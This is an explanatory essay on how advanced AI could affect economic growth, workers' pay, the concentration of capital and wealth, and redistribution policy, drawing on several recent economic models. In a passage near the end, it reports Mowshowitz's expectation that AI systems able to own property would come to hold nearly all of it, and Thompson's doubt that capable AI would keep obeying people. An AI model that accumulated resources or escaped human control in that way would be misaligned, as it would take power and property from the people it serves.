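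The two records are compatible because AI companies are still small relative to the economy. A combined revenue of $100 billion is about 0.3% of US GDP, so underestimating it by half would hardly have changed a growth forecast. Much of that revenue also comes from abroad or from firms that use AI to make other products, and GDP counts only final products.

Todd's result is a good reason to expect AI to improve faster than most people think, but it doesn't show that growth forecasts are too low by a similar amount. Growth also depends on how much of the improvement reaches the rest of the economy, and the forecasters who were right about AI have no comparable record of predicting that. Company leaders came closest on AI, but this is little reason to trust their growth forecasts more, because they had inside knowledge of their own models that doesn't extend to hospitals or building sites.

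Current forecasts still differ enormously. Several in the table come from a survey of estimates by the Canadian bank BMO.

| Forecaster | Addition to annual US growth |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 points |
| Most private-sector economists, in BMO's survey | 0.1 to 0.3 points |
| Executives, in Yotzov and colleagues | About 0.5 points |
| Anthropic's researchers, early 2026 | 1.0 to 1.2 points |
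| Moll and Imas, who expect total growth of 4 to 5% | 2 to 3 points |
| Amodei, who has predicted total growth of 10 to 15% | 8 to 13 points |

Anthropic's researchers estimated the gain at 1.8 points in November 2025 and later lowered it. Their figures, like those of most economists in the table, are for labor productivity and assume AI roughly like today's. Moll and Imas's forecast is more informative about the claim, because they accept that AI capabilities have begun to explode and still expect growth to stay below 10%. Their forecast differs from Amodei's mostly because they disagree with him about the economy.

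Elon Musk's forecast will be the first that can be checked. According to The Korea Times, he expects AI to double US growth to more than 4% in 2027. One quarter of 4.3% growth isn't enough to confirm the forecast, because growth would have to stay at that pace for a year, and economists would still have to work out how much of it came from companies buying computers.

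## Would self-improving AI keep widening the pay gap between workers?

Jackson and Kanik expect AI to lower the pay of the workers it replaces, even as the economy grows quickly. They find that if AI also helps make more AI, the pay gap between those workers and the people who build AI never stops growing. Other economists expect AI to narrow pay gaps, because it could let people with less training do work that only experts can do now.

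### How the price of AI sets people's pay

Jackson and Kanik divide workers by their role in the economy instead of their level of skill:

- Replaceable workers do tasks that AI can do instead, such as translation, customer service, routine coding and legal clerking.
- Builders, such as machine learning engineers and software architects, make AI. They can also work for ordinary companies.
- Other workers, such as teachers, nurses and managers, use AI but neither compete with it nor make it.

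In the model, one unit of AI does the work of one replaceable worker. As long as ordinary companies use both, the two must cost the same, or companies would switch entirely to the cheaper one. The pay of replaceable workers therefore equals the price of AI and falls with it. Builders' pay rises because AI companies that become more productive can pay them more, and ordinary companies have to match those offers. Other workers' pay rises in proportion to total output.

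AI companies also employ some replaceable workers, for example to test AI systems. In Jackson and Kanik's main example, the two groups contribute equally to making AI. One builder and one replaceable worker together produce enough AI to do the work of A replaceable workers, where A is the productivity of AI production. The cost of making a unit of AI is then

cost of AI = 2 × √(builder pay × replaceable pay) ÷ A

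Competition pushes the price of AI down to this cost, and the price also equals replaceable workers' pay. Setting the two equal gives

builder pay ÷ replaceable pay = (A ÷ 2)^2

At a productivity of 2, two people make enough AI to replace two people, so AI only just becomes worth using and both groups earn the same. At a productivity of 3, builders earn 2.25 times as much as the other group.

The formula does not include the number of workers in each group. If a government trained thousands of new builders, builders' pay would start to fall. AI would then cost less to make, so replaceable workers' pay would fall too, until the pay ratio was back where it started. Training would still help the people who became builders, but it wouldn't narrow the pay gap between the two jobs.

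AI companies can also have this effect without employing many people. A translator faces the same competition from AI at a given price whether a thousand people or a million work on making it.

### What changes when AI helps to make AI

In the basic model, the pay gap stops growing when productivity reaches about 3.46 and builders earn three times as much as replaceable workers. At that point, every replaceable worker has left ordinary companies for an AI company. The model assumes that AI can't do their work there, so they no longer compete with it, and each group receives a fixed share of total output.

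Jackson and Kanik then let AI do the replaceable workers' jobs inside AI companies too. Those workers also compete with AI in their new jobs, and the formula still applies. At a productivity of 10, builders earn 25 times as much as replaceable workers.

The table shows how each group's pay changes when the groups are equally large and equally important in ordinary production. Pay starts at 100 for each group.

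| Productivity of AI production | Replaceable workers' pay | Builders' pay | Other workers' pay, and total output | Builder pay ÷ replaceable pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 3.46 | 55 | 165 | 110 | 3 |
| 10, if AI doesn't help to make AI | 78 | 235 | 157 | 3 |
| 10, if AI helps to make AI | 14.5 | 364 | 189 | 25 |

When productivity reaches 3.46, replaceable workers have lost 45% of their pay, although output has risen by only 10%. In the basic model, their pay then begins to recover and returns to its original level once productivity reaches about 21. If AI helps to make AI, their pay instead keeps falling toward zero.

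Output keeps rising in both versions. In the basic model, its response to better AI levels off after 3.46, with each 10% rise in AI productivity adding about 3.2% to output. If AI helps to make AI, the same improvement adds more and more, up to a limit of about 6.6%.

### What the result depends on

Jackson and Kanik assume that productivity gains in making AI come from outside the model, so neither version shows self-reinforcing growth. If that productivity rose by 10% a year, output growth would settle at a steady rate of about 3.2% a year in the basic model, or 6.6% if AI helped to make AI. The pay gap would still widen by 21% a year, so this kind of inequality doesn't require explosive growth.

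The model also assumes that AI can never replace builders. The pay gap depends heavily on builders' share of the work of making AI. Suppose AI production becomes five times as productive as when AI first became worth using, and AI can do all the replaceable workers' jobs.

| Builders' share of the work of making AI | Builder pay ÷ replaceable pay |
|---|---|
| All | 5 |
| Half | 25 |
| A quarter | 625 |

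The less AI production depends on builders, the more they earn compared with replaceable workers, as long as AI companies still need some builders. Fully automated AI research would end that need, and with it the extra demand that raised builders' pay. If AI could also do their other work, they would become replaceable workers themselves. The model's predicted pay gap would close because both groups were losing. Jackson and Kanik note that part of the gains can also go to the owners of scarce inputs such as computers, energy and land. With no builders left, those owners would probably receive much more.

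People also can't move between groups in the model. In reality, a job that paid 25 times as much would attract many of the people who could learn to do it. The formula implies that the ratio would stay at 25, but a growing number of people would earn the higher pay. How many could switch depends on how hard the builders' work is to learn.

A widening gap between these groups isn't the same as rising pay inequality in general, because some replaceable workers earn a lot. For example, if a programmer earning $150,000 took the 45% pay cut in the second row of the first table and a nurse earning $75,000 got the 10% raise, both would earn $82,500. So even if the model were right, AI could make pay more equal for a while, then less equal again as the programmer's pay kept falling.

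The assumption that AI replaces workers one for one looks too strong for most jobs today. In Todd's coding example, AI costs a hundredth as much as a person, but companies still pay programmers because someone has to give the AI instructions and check its work. Jackson and Kanik show that their results point in the same direction when they change how well replaceable workers can substitute for builders in making AI. But the link between the price of AI and people's pay requires AI to be a near-perfect substitute for the people it competes with.

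Spending on AI roughly indicates how far along this path an economy is. In the main example, builders earn only about 1% more than replaceable workers when AI accounts for 0.3% of output, and 35% more when it accounts for 10%. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue was about 0.3% of US output in mid-2026, so the model predicts almost no effect on pay so far, and current wage data can do little to confirm or refute it.

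### Monopoly, and what compensation would cost

A monopoly on AI narrows the pay gap by charging more than AI costs to make. Jackson and Kanik show that the gap then depends on AI productivity divided by the markup (the price of AI divided by its cost). In the main example, when AI productivity is 3, a price 20% above cost would reduce the gap from 2.25 to about 1.56.

This smaller gap isn't a good reason to prefer a monopoly, because competition produces more output, and a government that taxed builders and gave the money to replaceable workers could leave both groups better off. Taxing only the monopolist's profit wouldn't raise enough to compensate replaceable workers at first, because they lose a lot before the profit becomes large. In Jackson and Kanik's simulation, the profit covers those losses only when AI is almost six times as productive as when companies first adopted it.

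Under competition, the necessary tax depends on the goal. If AI helps to make AI and productivity has reached 10, a 16% tax on builders' pay would keep replaceable workers at their original pay, while keeping the two groups' incomes equal would take a 48% tax. These rates leave out the other workers, whose pay rises anyway. As AI improves, the first tax peaks at 25% and then falls, because builders' pay grows faster than the losses they have to cover. The tax needed for equal incomes keeps rising. Both rates assume that people work just as much however high the tax is, so the real cost would be higher, especially for equal incomes.

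A company with a monopoly might not try to maximize profit. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) model an AI company that also cares about society as a whole and about disruption to the labor market. Seeking profit leads it to raise its price, while wanting to make the economy as productive as possible leads it to lower the price toward cost. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a high price for AI supports the pay of replaceable workers, so a company that wanted to protect them would also have a reason to charge more.

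### When AI makes expert work easier

Jackson and Kanik's model leaves out the possibility that AI lets people do jobs they couldn't do before. Autor and Thompson (2026) explain in *Expertise* that when automation takes over a job's simple tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people can do it and they earn more. If it takes over the expert tasks instead, more people can do the job, and they earn less.

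Computers took over the simpler tasks in bookkeepers' jobs, leaving work that demanded more expertise. In inventory clerks' jobs, they took over the expert part, and MIT Sloan reports that the number of clerks more than doubled while their real wages fell by 13%. A job whose pay has fallen can still benefit people who used to earn even less elsewhere. In a 2024 paper that Quartz describes, Autor argued that opening expert work to more people in this way could restore some of the middle-class jobs lost to earlier automation and globalization.

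In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) try to measure this effect for the whole US labor market. In their model, AI can make every worker faster at a task, do the task itself, or simplify it so it requires less skill. They estimate how skills affect pay using the careers of Americans surveyed since 1979, and use AI models to judge how AI would change 19,530 tasks.

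In the model, simplification narrows pay gaps because it makes underqualified workers more productive without changing the productivity of qualified ones. Workers' productivity falls with the square of the skill they lack. Suppose a worker two skill levels short of a job's requirement is half as productive as a qualified worker. If AI lowers the requirement by one level, the underqualified worker becomes about 84% as productive.

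In the scenario with moderate AI progress, AI saves workers about a quarter of their time on average and can do 22% of tasks by itself. Average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th falls by 24%, which would take a ratio of 5 down to 3.8. Almost all of the narrowing comes from simplification. The other two effects hardly change the gap but account for most of the rise in average wages.

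The results are much weaker when Althoff and Reichardt include the cost of adopting AI, which is highest for less skilled workers. The pay ratio then falls by 15% and average wages rise by only 0.3%. Because the average barely rises, most of the gains for the lowest-paid workers would have to come from lower pay for others. Making tools easier to use would therefore raise total pay more than it would reduce inequality.

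Some evidence suggests that AI is already making jobs easier. In occupations where the model predicts more simplification, employers have asked for less expertise in job advertisements since 2022, with no such trend before then. But the advertisements don't show how much employers pay. Althoff and Reichardt also rely on experiments in which less skilled workers gained most from AI, but the studies that Trammell and Korinek collect have mixed results.

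Simplifying work can also lower average skill over time, because people build skills by doing work that is slightly too hard for them and learn less when AI makes it easy. Althoff and Reichardt include this effect and find that it reduces wage growth without reversing it.

*Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2026) reaches a similar result through a different mechanism. When AI takes over one task in a job, the remaining tasks become more important, so people who are good at those tasks gain. Social skills become more valuable and analytical skills less so, and low earners gain more than high earners. But workers benefit on average only if AI affects a moderate part of their job, and they lose if it affects a large part.

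An AI that suggests diagnoses could let a nurse do part of a doctor's work. If a later version made the diagnoses alone, the nurse would lose that extra work and the doctor would have less to do. As AI keeps improving, moderate exposure to it may become high exposure, so the narrowing of pay gaps could be temporary.

Althoff and Reichardt find that pay gaps narrow even with rapid AI progress, which is evidence against continued widening. However, they study generative AI, which they expect to simplify manual skills such as repair and installation the least. This is partly why construction and manufacturing jobs become more important in their results. They don't cover a world where AI and robots can do nearly every job. They also don't model the people who make AI, who gain the most in Jackson and Kanik's model. Both papers could be right if AI narrows the pay gap between most workers while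 a small group of AI builders moves far ahead.

### New work for people

Automation can also create tasks that didn't exist before. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) reviews a framework in which companies assign each task to the workers or machines with the greatest relative advantage in it. When a machine takes over a task, demand falls for the people who used to do it, but a new task that suits people raises demand for workers again.

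Jackson and Kanik agree that their model leaves out new tasks, which they say are hard to predict. Such tasks could absorb many of the replaceable workers and keep their pay from falling as far as the price of AI does.

Between 2011 and 2023, 18% of American workers had jobs that first appeared after 1970, according to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* These jobs pay more because they require new expertise that few people have. They support workers' income as a whole but don't necessarily reduce inequality, because they most help the people who can acquire that expertise and don't help, for example, a displaced translator who can't.

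Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) point out that automation doesn't necessarily bring enough new work. In the decades after the Second World War, technology raised employment and wages for both high- and low-skilled workers. In the three decades before 2019, too little new work appeared to make up for the jobs automation removed. They expected AI to continue this pattern and increase inequality, but thought companies could instead design it to create new work for people.

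The speed of AI progress makes this harder. If 18% of workers moved into new kinds of jobs over roughly 45 years, an average of about 0.4% of the workforce moved each year. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth of about 15% a year requires machines to take over 10% of the remaining human tasks every year. The two figures measure different things, but new work would probably have to appear many times faster than in the past to keep up. AI might also speed up the invention of new jobs, but people benefit from those jobs only until AI can do them, and that period would shrink if AI learned each new task faster than the last.

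## Would income and wealth concentrate in the hands of capital owners?

If AI learned each new job as quickly as people invented it, people's incomes would depend less on their work and more on what they owned, and ownership is much less equal than pay. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay, economist Philip Trammell and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that AI will eventually produce the endless concentration of wealth that Thomas Piketty predicted. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because until now saving by the rich has tended to raise wages.

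### Why extra machines used to help workers

A worker with two hammers gains little from a third. If investors buy more machines while the number of workers stays the same, each extra machine adds less to output than the last, so the return on capital falls. Firms also compete harder for workers to run the machines, which raises wages.

If machines are of little use without workers, their owners can reduce their own total income by building too many of them. Trammell and Patel compare these owners to a few people who own all the wells in a desert. One owner who digs another well earns more. But if they all keep digging until water is plentiful, its price falls by a larger proportion than the amount they sell rises, and their total income shrinks.

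The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines whether this happens. Suppose capital receives a third of income at first, and measure capital per worker as a multiple of its starting level. The standard formula is then

capital income ÷ wages = ½ × (capital per worker)^a, where a = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

If σ is below one, a is negative, and capital's share of income falls as capital accumulates.

| Capital per worker | Capital share at σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.25 | σ = 2 |
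|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 20% | 33% | 36% | 41% |
| 10 | 5% | 33% | 44% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 33% | 56% | 83% |

Doubling capital per worker raises wages in every column, but its effect on owners' total income depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. At an elasticity of 0.5, wages rise by 44% and the return on each machine falls by 64%, so owners' total income falls. At an elasticity of 2, wages rise by only 14% and the return falls by only 20%, so owners' total income grows by 61%.

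Most evidence puts today's economy on the left side of this table. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor in the United States. They add that companies mostly invent ways to save labor, which suggests labor is the scarcer input. Piketty's main evidence for the opposite view is that capital's share of income dipped in Britain and France in the mid-20th century, when both countries had relatively little capital. Trammell and Patel think heavy regulation of capital, among other causes, could explain the dip.

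### What full automation would change

Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean an economy with plentiful machines in which every product has a machine-made version that customers accept as a close substitute. People might still work, but production wouldn't need them. Adding robots would no longer require adding more workers, so the return on each robot wouldn't fall as their number grew, and capital's share of income would approach 100%.

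Income would then be about as unequal as wealth. The Gini coefficient runs from 0 for complete equality to 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth. Trammell and Patel expect a figure above 0.75 after automation, because the poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. Ordinary houses aren't used in automated production, so company shares would gain much more. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares, and the poorest half own 1%.

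Even if everyone saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Differences in saving and returns would then widen the gap further. When all income comes from capital, a family's wealth grows each year by its saving rate times its return. For example, two families might each start with $1 million. The Greens earn a 10% return and save 80% of it, so their wealth grows by 8% a year. The Browns earn 8% and save half, so theirs grows by 4%.

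| Years | The Greens | The Browns | Greens' wealth ÷ Browns' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $6.8 million | $2.7 million | 2.6 |
| 50 | $47 million | $7.1 million | 6.6 |
| 100 | $2,200 million | $50 million | 44 |

In this example, the difference in saving matters more than the difference in returns. If the Browns also earned 10% but still saved half, the Greens would be about 17 times as rich after a century. If the Browns saved 80% but still earned 8%, the Greens would be only 4.5 times as rich.

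Fast growth speeds up the divergence. If both families' returns tripled, the Greens would be almost 13 times as rich as the Browns after 25 years instead of 2.6 times. The Browns would still get much richer in either case, with their wealth growing 50-fold in the original example, so this is an argument about relative wealth, not poverty. The families at risk of poverty are those that start with nothing, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

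### Private companies, heirs and poor countries

Rich families can earn higher returns partly because they can invest in private companies. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by late 2025, according to Trammell and Patel, who attribute the rise to the growing value of technology that outsiders find hard to assess. Only large investors can pay experts to examine such companies. AI might narrow the gap between large and small investors by making these companies easier to value.

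Small investors can own part of some private companies indirectly. Trammell and Patel note that public companies such as Microsoft can own part of private ones such as OpenAI. Small investors can also buy shares directly once a private company lists on the stock market, but by then its fastest growth is usually over. If an AI company first sold shares to the public when it was worth $1.5 trillion, its founders, employees and private investors would already have received the gains up to that point. New shareholders would earn a tenfold return only if the company's value reached $15 trillion, nearly half of US annual output. A listing would therefore let the public share in later gains, but the earlier gains would remain concentrated.

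Inheritance would also matter much more. At present, young people save part of their wages for retirement, and the capital they build up raises the wages of the next generation. Without wages, a child's wealth would depend almost entirely on how much their parents passed on, and a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more families to use trusts that stop heirs from spending the money. Charitable foundations could also become enormous. US law requires most of them to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but one that earned 30% and spent 5% would grow by a quarter each year.

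Poor countries could lose their main route to higher incomes. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and methods make their underused workers much more productive. If machines need no workers, investors lose this reason to build in poor countries. As a first approximation, each country's income per person would then stay in proportion to the capital it started with. Countries with cheap energy could still attract data centers, as the Gulf states do. But natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own much of those in poor countries.

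### Would capital's share keep rising?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could make machines easy substitutes for workers, which would raise capital's share of income. But he doubts that the share would get anywhere near 100%, because investors stop adding machines when the return no longer covers the value that machines lose each year plus the 3 to 5% that savers want for waiting.

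With an elasticity of 2, owners could stop adding capital early. In the table of capital shares, the return at that elasticity falls toward a third of its starting level but never below it. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital earns 11.5% a year before wear and tear, which costs 5%. A third of 11.5% is less than 4%, so owners would eventually lose money on each new machine. If they required a 3% return after wear and tear, they would stop adding capital at about 3.4 times the original amount per worker, when capital's share would be 48%.

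Albrecht adds that fast progress makes machines lose value sooner. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year because better hardware replaces it, investors need a return of at least 33% a year indefinitely.

This obstacle is weaker than it looks, because the progress that makes old machines obsolete also makes new ones cheaper. Suppose a machine costs $100 and earns $20 a year, a 20% return that falls below the 33% threshold. If prices fall by 30% a year, the same machine costs $49 two years later and returns 41%, provided its work is still worth $20. Albrecht's argument therefore works well for an economy that keeps copying the same machines, but less well for one whose machines keep improving. If AI speeds up research, as the first link in the chain requires, machines are more likely to keep improving.

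Customers could also keep labor's share up by paying for human work. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects a growing "relational sector" of goods and services whose value depends on a person having provided them. In a conversation with Patel, Imas compared today's worries with those of the early-1800s economist David Ricardo. Ricardo correctly foresaw that machines would take over the jobs of the time. But products got cheaper, people spent the savings on services, and in 2026 the proportion of prime-age Americans with jobs was near its record high.

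Patel objected that only people care whether a person made the coffee. Companies that sell robots and chips to each other would have no reason to pay for human work, and that part of the economy could grow much faster than the human part. If machines do everything else, then

labor share = share of income that people spend × share of that spending on human work

If people spend 60% of their income, and half of that goes on human work, workers receive 30% of all income. If most income goes to families like the Greens, who spend only 20%, and half of that still goes on human work, workers receive 10%. So Imas's argument depends on the owners' saving rate as well as their tastes. Imas says economists lack good data even on how people's spending changes as prices fall.

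If the economy grew tenfold and workers received only 10% of it, they would still earn about two-thirds more than they do now. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, an essay published by the research group Forethought, argues that wages would probably rise even after machines could do everything people can, because people and machines would still gain from trade. Italians similarly earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world. The essay also acknowledges that wages could fall to zero.

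### Would today's owners keep their property?

Trammell and Patel assume that families can hold on to their wealth for generations while AI transforms nearly everything else. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that their conclusion follows from their assumptions, but finds some of the unstated ones implausible. Their argument requires that people stay in control of AI and keep owning most capital, and that governments respect private property on any scale, even if a few people own whole galaxies. Mowshowitz expects that if AI systems could own property, they would end up with nearly all of it, because they would be the best investors.

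Ben Thompson raises a similar doubt in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Thompson finds it odd that AI could become so capable and still obey people and the property laws of 2025. He expects ideas about property to change considerably if AI makes goods abundant.

These objections greatly weaken a forecast for the 22nd century, but they weaken one for the 2030s much less, because today's laws will probably still apply in most countries then. They also give little reason to expect equality, since most people would still own very little if owners lost their property to AI systems or to a small ruling group.

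Mowshowitz also questions whether unequal wealth is a problem in itself, arguing that a person who lives very well loses nothing when someone else owns a galaxy. He sees a greater danger in the rich using their wealth to gain political power.

### Concentration without full automation

Wealth can concentrate long before machines do all the work. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) models families that save and invest but occasionally lose or spend their whole fortune and start again with only their wages. Automation raises the demand for capital. People supply more of it only if it pays better, so the return on wealth rises and stays higher. Families that keep their fortunes then get richer faster, and wealth becomes more concentrated at the top. Because owners receive part of the gain from automation as a higher return, wages at the bottom can stagnate.

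They estimate that the return on wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, although the return on government bonds fell. When they simulate the automation of routine jobs over that period, their measure of inequality among top earners rises from 0.54 to 0.65. This means that someone at the threshold of the top 0.1% goes from earning about 3.5 times as much as someone at the threshold of the top 1% to earning about 4.5 times as much.

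The simulated increase is about 75% of the one that Piketty and two co-authors estimated from US data. That probably overstates the effect of automation, because Moll and colleagues assumed enough automation to explain the entire fall in labor's share of income, and other causes, such as companies' growing market power, may have contributed to that fall. Still, the mechanism doesn't require robots that build robots or an elasticity of substitution above one between capital and labor as a whole.

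A newer model suggests the rise in inequality could be temporary. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) separates AI software from the chips, robots and other equipment it runs on, and compares how income shares change as AI becomes more capable.

| What AI can do | Software's share of income | Human work's share | Equipment's share | Inequality |
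|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help people as a tool | Rises, then falls to zero | Recovers | Settles below 100% | Rises, then returns toward its old level |
| Do some essential tasks alone | Rises for longer, then falls to zero | Recovers | Settles below 100% | Rises for longer, then returns toward its old level |
| Do all essential tasks | May rise sharply, then falls to zero | Falls to zero | Approaches 100% | Rises, perhaps overshoots, and stays high |

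As long as some essential tasks need people, AI eventually becomes so plentiful that it earns little, while human work stays scarce and well paid. If AI can do all the essential tasks, equipment such as chips and robots becomes the scarce input, and its owners gain in the long run. Companies that develop AI models gain only if they also own the equipment.

The fall in inequality in the first two cases depends on Growiec and colleagues' assumption that inequality within each kind of ownership stays constant, an assumption that Moll and colleagues' work calls into question. Under it, overall inequality changes only when income shifts between software, equipment and work. But people who own AI software while it is expensive could use their profits to buy land, shares and equipment. Wealth could then remain much more concentrated than before, even if software's share of income returned to zero.

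### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues, economists at Anthropic, have quantified the early part of this process in three scenarios, in which AI does 4%, 12% or 30% of the work tasks in the US economy by 2030. The table compares the results with an economy without AI.

| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
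| Total labor income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Return on capital after wear and tear (6.5% without AI) | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Wages in office, sales and professional jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in all other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

In the extreme scenario, labor's share falls by a quarter while the economy grows almost a third larger than it would have been, so workers' total income hardly changes and nearly all the extra output goes to capital owners. In the milder substantial scenario, labor's share falls by about four percentage points in four years, almost as much as the US labor share fell over the four decades after 1980.

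The results for wages depend on how much more capital investors supply when returns rise. In the main version, a 1% rise in the return on capital before depreciation leads investors to supply 3% more capital. If they supplied only 1% more, average wages in the extreme scenario would be 9% lower than without AI, instead of 10% higher. If they supplied unlimited capital at today's return, wages would be 30% higher. Korinek and colleagues chose the 3% figure and did not measure it. Labor's share stays between 41 and 49% in all these versions, so it depends less on this assumption.

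The model doesn't distinguish rich families from poor ones, so it can't show how many people would receive the income that goes to capital. Anthropic's public summary, *What will our economic future look like?*, also reports criticism from economists who read a draft. Some considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, and more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

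### What taxes and shared ownership would change

Korinek and colleagues calculate that in the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep the income of office, sales and professional workers where it would have been without AI. Everyone else would still be more than 20% better off. The transfer would be roughly as large as Social Security and Medicare combined, and no country has made one of that size in response to a new technology. Compensation would be much harder to afford if AI replaced many workers but made tasks only moderately cheaper, and investors were slow to add capital, because it would then use up 84% of the gain in GDP.

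Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive tax on capital, ideally worldwide. Albrecht replies that such a tax would hurt workers as long as wages still matter. If savers insist on a certain after-tax return, they invest less when capital is taxed. Workers then have fewer machines, and their wages fall.

How much they lose depends on how strongly savers react. One example is a 25% tax on the 6.5% that capital earns, after wear and tear, in the economy with an elasticity of 2.

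| How savers react | Change in capital | Workers' lost wages, as a share of original national income | Tax revenue, on the same scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| They insist on 6.5% after tax | −39% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| They accept less, as in Korinek and colleagues' main version | −21% | 2.5% | 4.3% |

In the first row, workers lose even if the government gives them all the revenue, and in the second row they gain. Moll and colleagues consider the less extreme reaction more realistic, which favors the tax. But neither row accounts for investors moving their capital abroad. Trammell and Patel point out that fast growth makes this easier, because investors can put their new money elsewhere. If capital earns 5% a year, an untaxed country that starts with as much capital as a taxed one needs about a decade to have twice as much. At a return of 100%, it needs one year.

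Once wages are a tiny part of income, the main drawback of a capital tax is slower growth. An economy that earns 20% on its capital and reinvests half of that grows by 10% a year. If the government takes 40% of the return, people spend all the revenue, and owners still reinvest half of what they keep, growth falls to 6%. Trammell and Patel accept the slower growth.

If people reinvest the revenue, growth falls less and the gap between families narrows more. Suppose the government takes 2% of the Greens' and the Browns' wealth every year, splits the money equally between them, and requires both to invest it.

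| After 100 years | No tax | 2% tax, shared equally and reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| The Greens | $2,200 million | $1,264 million |
| The Browns | $50 million | $310 million |
| Greens' wealth ÷ Browns' | 44 | 4 |

The gap stops growing at a little over four to one, although the two families' combined wealth is 30% smaller than without the tax. If the Browns spent their payments instead, they would live better at first, but the gap in wealth would keep widening.

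This is an argument for universal basic capital, in which everyone owns a share of the economy's capital and receives income from it. Growiec and colleagues think people should not be able to sell these shares, because ownership would otherwise concentrate again. A universal basic income funded by capital taxes can spread income just as evenly, but it leaves ownership with a few people, who would have a reason to lobby for smaller payments. Growiec and colleagues also find that a tax on the use of AI models could reduce inequality at first but would eventually raise very little, since software's share of income falls to zero in all three of their cases.

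Preventing poverty would take much less redistribution than closing the gap between rich and poor. The United States produces about $100,000 per person a year. If that rose tenfold, a tax raising 5% of national income would give everyone about $50,000 a year. Mowshowitz makes the same point about a very rich economy, provided people still control the government that collects the tax.

Poor countries would have much less to tax, because most of the machines would belong to people elsewhere. Their governments could buy shares in foreign companies before full automation arrives. But a country that earned $2,000 per person and invested 5% of it every year would have put in only $1,000 per person after a decade.

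## Could rising inequality bring the growth to an end?

If most income went to the owners of AI and machines, workers would have less to save and spend. Some economists think this could stop the growth that AI started, even without political resistance such as opposition to data centers. In some of their models, people save too little to pay for new machines, while in others people spend too little and firms run out of customers.

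### When savings come only from wages

Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff and Guillermo Lagarda describe the danger of too little saving in *Robots Are Us*, which they first wrote with Jeffrey Sachs about ten years ago. In their model, people work and save while they are young, then spend all their savings when they are old and leave nothing to their children. Some young people can choose between writing software and providing personal services, while others can only provide services. Software and machines produce all other goods.

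Kotlikoff explains in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* that longer-lasting software first causes a boom, because employers pay more for code that stays useful. Wages rise, young people save more, and their savings pay for more machines. But old code piles up. If 70% of it survives from one generation to the next, people can keep the same amount of software by writing only 30% as much new code as when none survived. Young programmers then compete with code written by people who have retired or died. Kotlikoff's example is chess, where nobody has needed a better program to beat people since IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

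As programming pays less, programmers move into personal services, and the extra competition lowers pay there too. Young people save less, so the next generation has fewer machines to use with its software, and wages fall again.

Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes a simulation in which young people save 20% of their income and the share of code that survives rises from zero to 70%. National income rises by 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below its starting point. In the long run, wages are 25% lower and the stock of machines is 65% smaller. The generation that lives through the boom gains, but later generations end up worse off than if software had never improved.

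Lower wages can't explain the whole loss of machines. If young people save a fixed share of their wages, a 25% fall in wages cuts their saving by about 25%, not 65%. In a podcast conversation with Imas, Empiricrafting's *Demand Collapse, Bargaining with Machines, and Behavioral AI Economics*, Benzell gives another reason, which is that automation also draws investment away from the equipment that makes people's work more valuable.

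The result depends above all on the assumption that saving comes out of wages. When machines are scarce, each one earns a high return, which would normally lead people to save more. In this model, old people receive that return and spend it, while young people can save only from their wages. If young people save 85% of their income instead of 20%, the same technology makes people permanently better off.

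Kotlikoff defends the assumption that the old spend everything by pointing to the public debts and environmental damage that older generations leave behind. These are better evidence of how people vote than of how they treat their own children, and rich families, who own most of the capital, do pass on large fortunes. Kotlikoff accepts that some owners would have more than they could spend in a lifetime, and expects them to move their capital abroad for their heirs to use up. That would hurt the country they left, but the machines would still exist elsewhere.

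In some versions of a related model in *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015), small improvements in robots make future generations poorer, while large ones make them richer. So the danger may be greater with moderate AI progress than with the very rapid progress that self-improving AI might bring.

Benzell also concedes that the result is unstable if even one large group, such as a university endowment or the Catholic Church, keeps saving. Suppose patient investors own 1% of the original machines, earn 10% a year and reinvest all of it. After 35 years their machines equal 28% of the original stock, and after about 44 years they have replaced the missing 65%. It would take longer in practice, because returns fall as machines become plentiful. Growth would then recover, but these investors would own most of the economy.

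### When each firm lays off its rivals' customers

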